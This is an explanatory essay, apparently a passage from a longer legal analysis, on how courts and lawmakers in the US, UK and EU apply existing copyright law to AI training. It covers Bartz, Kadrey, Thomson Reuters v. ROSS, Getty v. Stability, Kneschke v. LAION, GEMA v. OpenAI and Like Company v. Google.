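Two federal judges in San Francisco applied the 1976 fair use section to language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He did not extend this to the millions of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded and kept in a permanent library. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but only because the thirteen authors who sued offered so little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with those it was trained on.

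These judges disagreed about how to weigh effects on the market, but both accepted that the Copyright Act of 1976 governs chatbot training. They based their rulings on the four fair use factors, not on anything Congress has done or failed to do about AI.

The Third Circuit, the court that decided *Wyndham*, took the same approach in September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions. To train it, ROSS hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question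 and four to six passages from opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. The memo writers took many of the questions from headnotes. The trial judge found that they had followed 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in reply to ROSS's argument that Thomson Reuters was trying to squelch an innovative technology. She observed that copyright disputes often involve new technology and that her court regularly applies the old principles to it. The panel held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. It also held that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

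The opinion is less helpful on chatbots. ROSS's engine only returned passages from existing judicial opinions, so it was not generative, and the company openly advertised it as a rival to Westlaw. A company that trains a general model on novels can say that its product differs in both respects. Writing for a group of rights holders, Madigan (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and thinks the court misapplied the *merger* doctrine, which denies protection when there are very few ways to express an idea. Both sides assume that copyright law applies, though they disagree about what it allows.

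According to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, ROSS pointed the court to a Justice Department statement on AI, and Thomson Reuters answered that the statement did not support ROSS's fair use defense. The court ruled against ROSS a few weeks later. A department's current AI policy is even weaker evidence of what Congress meant in 1976 than a later Congress's vote would be.

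### Advice to leave the question alone

American officials have mostly advised Congress not to legislate on whether training is lawful, though for different reasons.

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training in May 2025. It expected some training to be fair use and some not. It was most critical of companies that use vast numbers of works commercially to produce material that competes with those works, especially if the companies got them illegally. Even so, the office thought government intervention would be premature, because a market in training licenses was already growing. If that market failed in a particular field, Congress could consider *extended collective licensing*, in which an organization licenses a whole class of works, including those of authors who never joined it but haven't opted out.

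In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national law on AI. The administration said it believes training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but acknowledged that others disagree. It recommended that the courts settle the question and that Congress do nothing to affect the answer. It also suggested that Congress might help authors bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, but said such a statute should not address when a company needs a license.

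If Congress set up a system for negotiating licenses without saying whether AI companies need them, an author could argue that Congress must have thought they did. A company could answer that people often pay for permission they may not need, to avoid a lawsuit. If the statute expressly took no position on whether licenses are required, a judge would not have to choose between these inferences.

The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch introduced in July 2025, takes a similar approach through a subpoena process. A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained a model on her work could have a court clerk issue a subpoena for the developer's records. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the work, though the developer could try to rebut that presumption. The presumption covers only copying, not infringement, so a developer that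 had copied a novel could still argue fair use.

A novelist cannot litigate fair use until she knows whether the company copied her book. The bill, which has not become law, would therefore serve a purpose whichever way the courts ruled on fair use. Its aim of exposing copying does not imply that Congress considers the copying unlawful.

### Britain's argument about whether the law was clear

In Britain, the dispute was partly about whether the government should have called the law uncertain. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act of 1988 has no general fair use exception, and the exception Britain added in 2014 for analyzing works by computer covers only noncommercial research. A company that copies novels in Britain to train a commercial model therefore has no obvious exception to rely on.

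In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. It said that how copyright law applied to training was disputed, and argued that the uncertainty was holding back both AI companies and the creative industries. It preferred a new exception that would allow commercial training unless rights holders opted out.

Musicians, publishers and film-makers replied that there was no uncertainty, because the act already required a license. They said the problem was that AI companies ignored this requirement and nobody could see what the companies had copied. Baroness Kidron, a film director who led the campaign in the House of Lords, made this argument repeatedly.

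The disagreement over the word had practical consequences. A new exception looks like a compromise between two plausible positions if the law is uncertain, but if the law is clear, it takes something away from authors and gives it to AI companies. An official statement that the law is unclear can also weaken an author's position in license negotiations, because the company can quote it and offer less. The statement would carry little weight in court, where a judge would interpret the 1988 act itself rather than a minister's 2024 description of it.

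The two sides were partly arguing about different questions, so neither was entirely right. Rights holders had the better argument about commercial copying in Britain. The law was much less clear about models trained abroad and then offered to British users, which include many of the best-known models.

*Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) shows the difference between whether existing law can cover an AI model and whether the model infringes it. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of training its image generator on millions of them. It dropped the training claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that any training had happened in the UK. It still claimed that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK, under provisions Parliament had written with things like pirated records in mind. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that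 an "article" in those provisions could be intangible, so they could in principle cover a model supplied online. But she held that this model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. The High Court later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

The judge based both conclusions on the wording of the 1988 act. The first favored Getty, since the act could cover an intangible thing without mentioning AI. The second favored Stability because of what the model contained, which a new AI statute would not have changed.

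Meanwhile, the Lords were trying to add AI provisions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. One of Kidron's amendments would have had ministers make rules requiring the operators of web crawlers and large AI models to comply with UK copyright law. If the vitamin company's reasoning were right, requiring these operators to obey copyright law would prove that they had previously been free to ignore it, which is absurd.

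The House of Commons removed the amendment, and after several rounds between the two houses the bill passed in June 2025 without any new rule on training. The act required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. In a progress statement that December, the government reported that 88% of respondents to its online questionnaire wanted licenses in all cases, while 3% chose the option ministers had preferred.

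In the report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would not change copyright law until it was confident that a reform would work for both industries. The 1988 act therefore still governs training in Britain, with the same wording as before the consultation. A developer could try to cite the dropping of the proposed exception as a sign that ministers thought training needed no new permission, and an author could cite the original proposal as a sign that they thought it did. Both arguments would be weak, because the government had said the law was disputed and then left it unchanged.

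### The EU's mining exceptions

The EU, unlike the United States and Britain, has both an older copyright exception that might cover commercial training and a newer AI law that mentions that exception. Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts America's general defense with the EU's specific exceptions for *text and data mining* in the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analyzing digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns or correlations.

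Article 3 allows research organizations, libraries and museums to copy works for mining in scientific research, and rights holders cannot object. Article 4 allows anyone to do so for any purpose, including profit, if they have lawful access to the work and the rights holder has not reserved her rights "in an appropriate manner", which for online content means in a machine-readable form.

The directive's drafters anticipated one form of the novelist's inference, that a new exception for mining might suggest all mining had been illegal before 2019. They wrote in recital 9 that mining sometimes involves no copying of protected material, and that an older exception for temporary copies continues to apply. So a researcher sued by a publisher over mining in 2017 could still use the defenses she had then.

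Article 4 of the 2019 directive does not mention training AI models. People began seriously disputing whether it covers training once chatbots arrived, and the AI Act of 2024 seemed to offer an answer. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations made under Article 4(3) of the directive. Recital 105 of the Act states that developers need vast amounts of text, images and other data, and may use mining techniques extensively to retrieve and analyze it. It also states that using protected content requires permission unless a copyright exception applies.

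An AI company would argue that these provisions presuppose that training is mining, because developers would otherwise have no reason to respect reservations that matter only under the mining exception. An author would respond that the last part of the recital leaves open which exceptions apply to which steps. The author's reading is consistent with the act's text, but the company's is hard to dismiss entirely, because Article 53(1)(c) would have little effect if no part of model development fell under Article 4.

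A technology trade group argues on its site, Project DISCO, that the 2019 exception and the AI Act together form a complete framework, and that most member states currently see no need for new legislation. This position is unusual for an industry whose members are often defendants. They want a court to hold that the older law covers AI because, in this case, it gives them permission.

### How two German courts read the exception

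The Hamburg Regional Court was the first to use the AI Act in this way, in *Kneschke v. LAION*, on September 27, 2024. LAION, a German nonprofit, had built a free data set of almost six billion links to online images, each paired with a description. In 2021 its software downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from an agency's website to check that the picture matched its description. The agency's terms of use forbade automated programs, and Kneschke sued over the copy.

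He lost because the court considered LAION's work scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of the exception for such research. That decided the case, but the court also discussed the general exception in Article 4. Critics of a broad reading had argued that the lawmakers of 2019 were not thinking of generative AI. The court replied that the EU legislature had since made clear that creating data sets for training falls within the mining exception, because Article 53(1)(c) requires AI developers to respect reservations under Article 4(3).

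This is the clearest example so far of a court treating an AI-specific rule as evidence of what an older copyright law meant. The court's inference is nearly the reverse of the vitamin company's, because it used the newer law to show that the older one covered AI.

This evidence also deserves some caution because the AI Act came three years after LAION copied the picture and five years after the directive. If this were an American case, the warning in *Price* about a later legislature's views would apply. The evidence is still better than a committee report, because the EU put the cross-reference in a binding article that makes practical sense only if the older exception applies to at least some of what AI developers do. But the cross-reference can't show that the exception covers every stage of development, and the Hamburg court was only considering the creation of a data set.

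The court also used the AI Act on a smaller point, whether an objection that Kneschke's agency had written in ordinary English was machine-readable. The judges leaned toward accepting it, which favored the photographer, partly because Article 53(1)(c) calls for developers to find reservations with "state-of-the-art technologies", and by 2024 these included programs that can read English.

Kneschke appealed, and in December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION, holding that both exceptions protected the nonprofit. It assessed the objection by what software could do in 2021, and Kneschke had not shown that a program could reliably have understood the agency's terms then. That is a sensible limit on using a later law as a guide. Even if the phrase in the AI Act helps explain what "machine-readable" means, LAION's programs in 2021 did not have the abilities of programs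 from 2024. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The Munich Regional Court reached a very different result on November 11, 2025, in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the words of well-known German songs in answer to simple prompts. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, OpenAI argued that its models store statistical correlations, not copies, and that the mining exceptions covered any copying. The court largely ruled for GEMA. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the court was convinced that two versions of the model contained the lyrics in a form users could reproduce, and that it ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

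The court decided the argument about mining based on the exception's purpose. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court read the exception as permitting copying in preparation for automated analysis. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, summarizes the result as covering the copies a company makes when it prepares training material, but not the training itself. Memorized lyrics remain in the model after the analysis is over, and the court concluded that keeping them there does not serve mining. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes that the judges distinguished the Hamburg ruling.

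The AI Act was already in force when the Munich court ruled, but its reference to Article 4 did not lead the court to extend the exception to memorized lyrics. This is consistent with the Hamburg ruling, which used the act to conclude that the exception covers the preparation of training data, a point the Munich court accepted. Article 53(1)(c) requires a compliance policy but does not address copies that end up in the finished model. A court that relied on the act to excuse such a copy would be reading far more into that duty than it contains.

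GEMA's case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The earlier finding in that case is in tension with *Getty*, where the English judge found no copies inside the model, but the courts heard different evidence about different systems. Neither finding depended on a law about AI.

### *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice of the EU may settle how far Article 4 goes, though perhaps not soon. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites that earn money from advertising, has sued over Google's chatbot, Gemini. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts the example at the center of the suit. One of the company's sites reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarize the article, it described a pool 25 metres long on the Tihany peninsula, which the article did not mention.

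A court in Budapest sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges on November 3 to leave the training questions unanswered. The Court often follows an Advocate General's advice but does not have to. Szpunar found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. In addition, Like Company was relying on a right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the *online use* of their publications, and he did not think training was an online use.

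The Advocate General answered the questions anyway for completeness, but warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers training on protected works generally lawful under the mining exception, which is a broader reading than the Munich court accepted. Under the limits Cornelißen (2026) describes in *EuGH-Gutachten*, a developer may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get around technical barriers, and it must respect machine-readable objections, including those in the *robots.txt* files that tell crawlers which pages to avoid.

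Szpunar also cites the AI Act's requirement that providers of large models publish a summary of their training data, since authors need some way to check whether a developer has respected their objections. This requirement helps authors use a right they already had under the older law, much as a disclosure bill like the TRAIN Act would.

Szpunar's advice on the chatbot's answers applies the press publishers' right to a technology that the directive does not mention. Gemini can retrieve web pages while it composes an answer, and Szpunar regards this as an online use. In his view, Google is free to repeat the facts in an article, but it may infringe if Gemini gets past a paywall, or if an answer follows the article's wording so recognizably that a reader no longer needs the original. He holds the provider responsible when such use is inherent in its business model or when it has not taken credible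 measures to prevent it. Gemini had made up much of the answer in Like Company's own example, which Rijo reports probably does not follow the article closely enough to infringe.

Some scholars had asked the Court not to rush. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned that an ambiguous description of a fast-changing technology could deprive Europe of some of AI's benefits. It also warned that a rash decision might push Europe toward an economy in which large foreign companies sell AI as a licensed service.

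The judges have begun to deliberate, and no date is set for the judgment. When the Court of Justice interprets a directive, it normally explains what the text has meant since it took effect. A ruling that Article 4 covers training would therefore apply to models trained in 2022, before the AI Act existed, and national courts would not need to infer anything from that act. If the judges follow Szpunar and decline to answer the training questions, developers will still be able to cite the Hamburg court's inference, but the Munich court's reasons for not extending it will also remain available.
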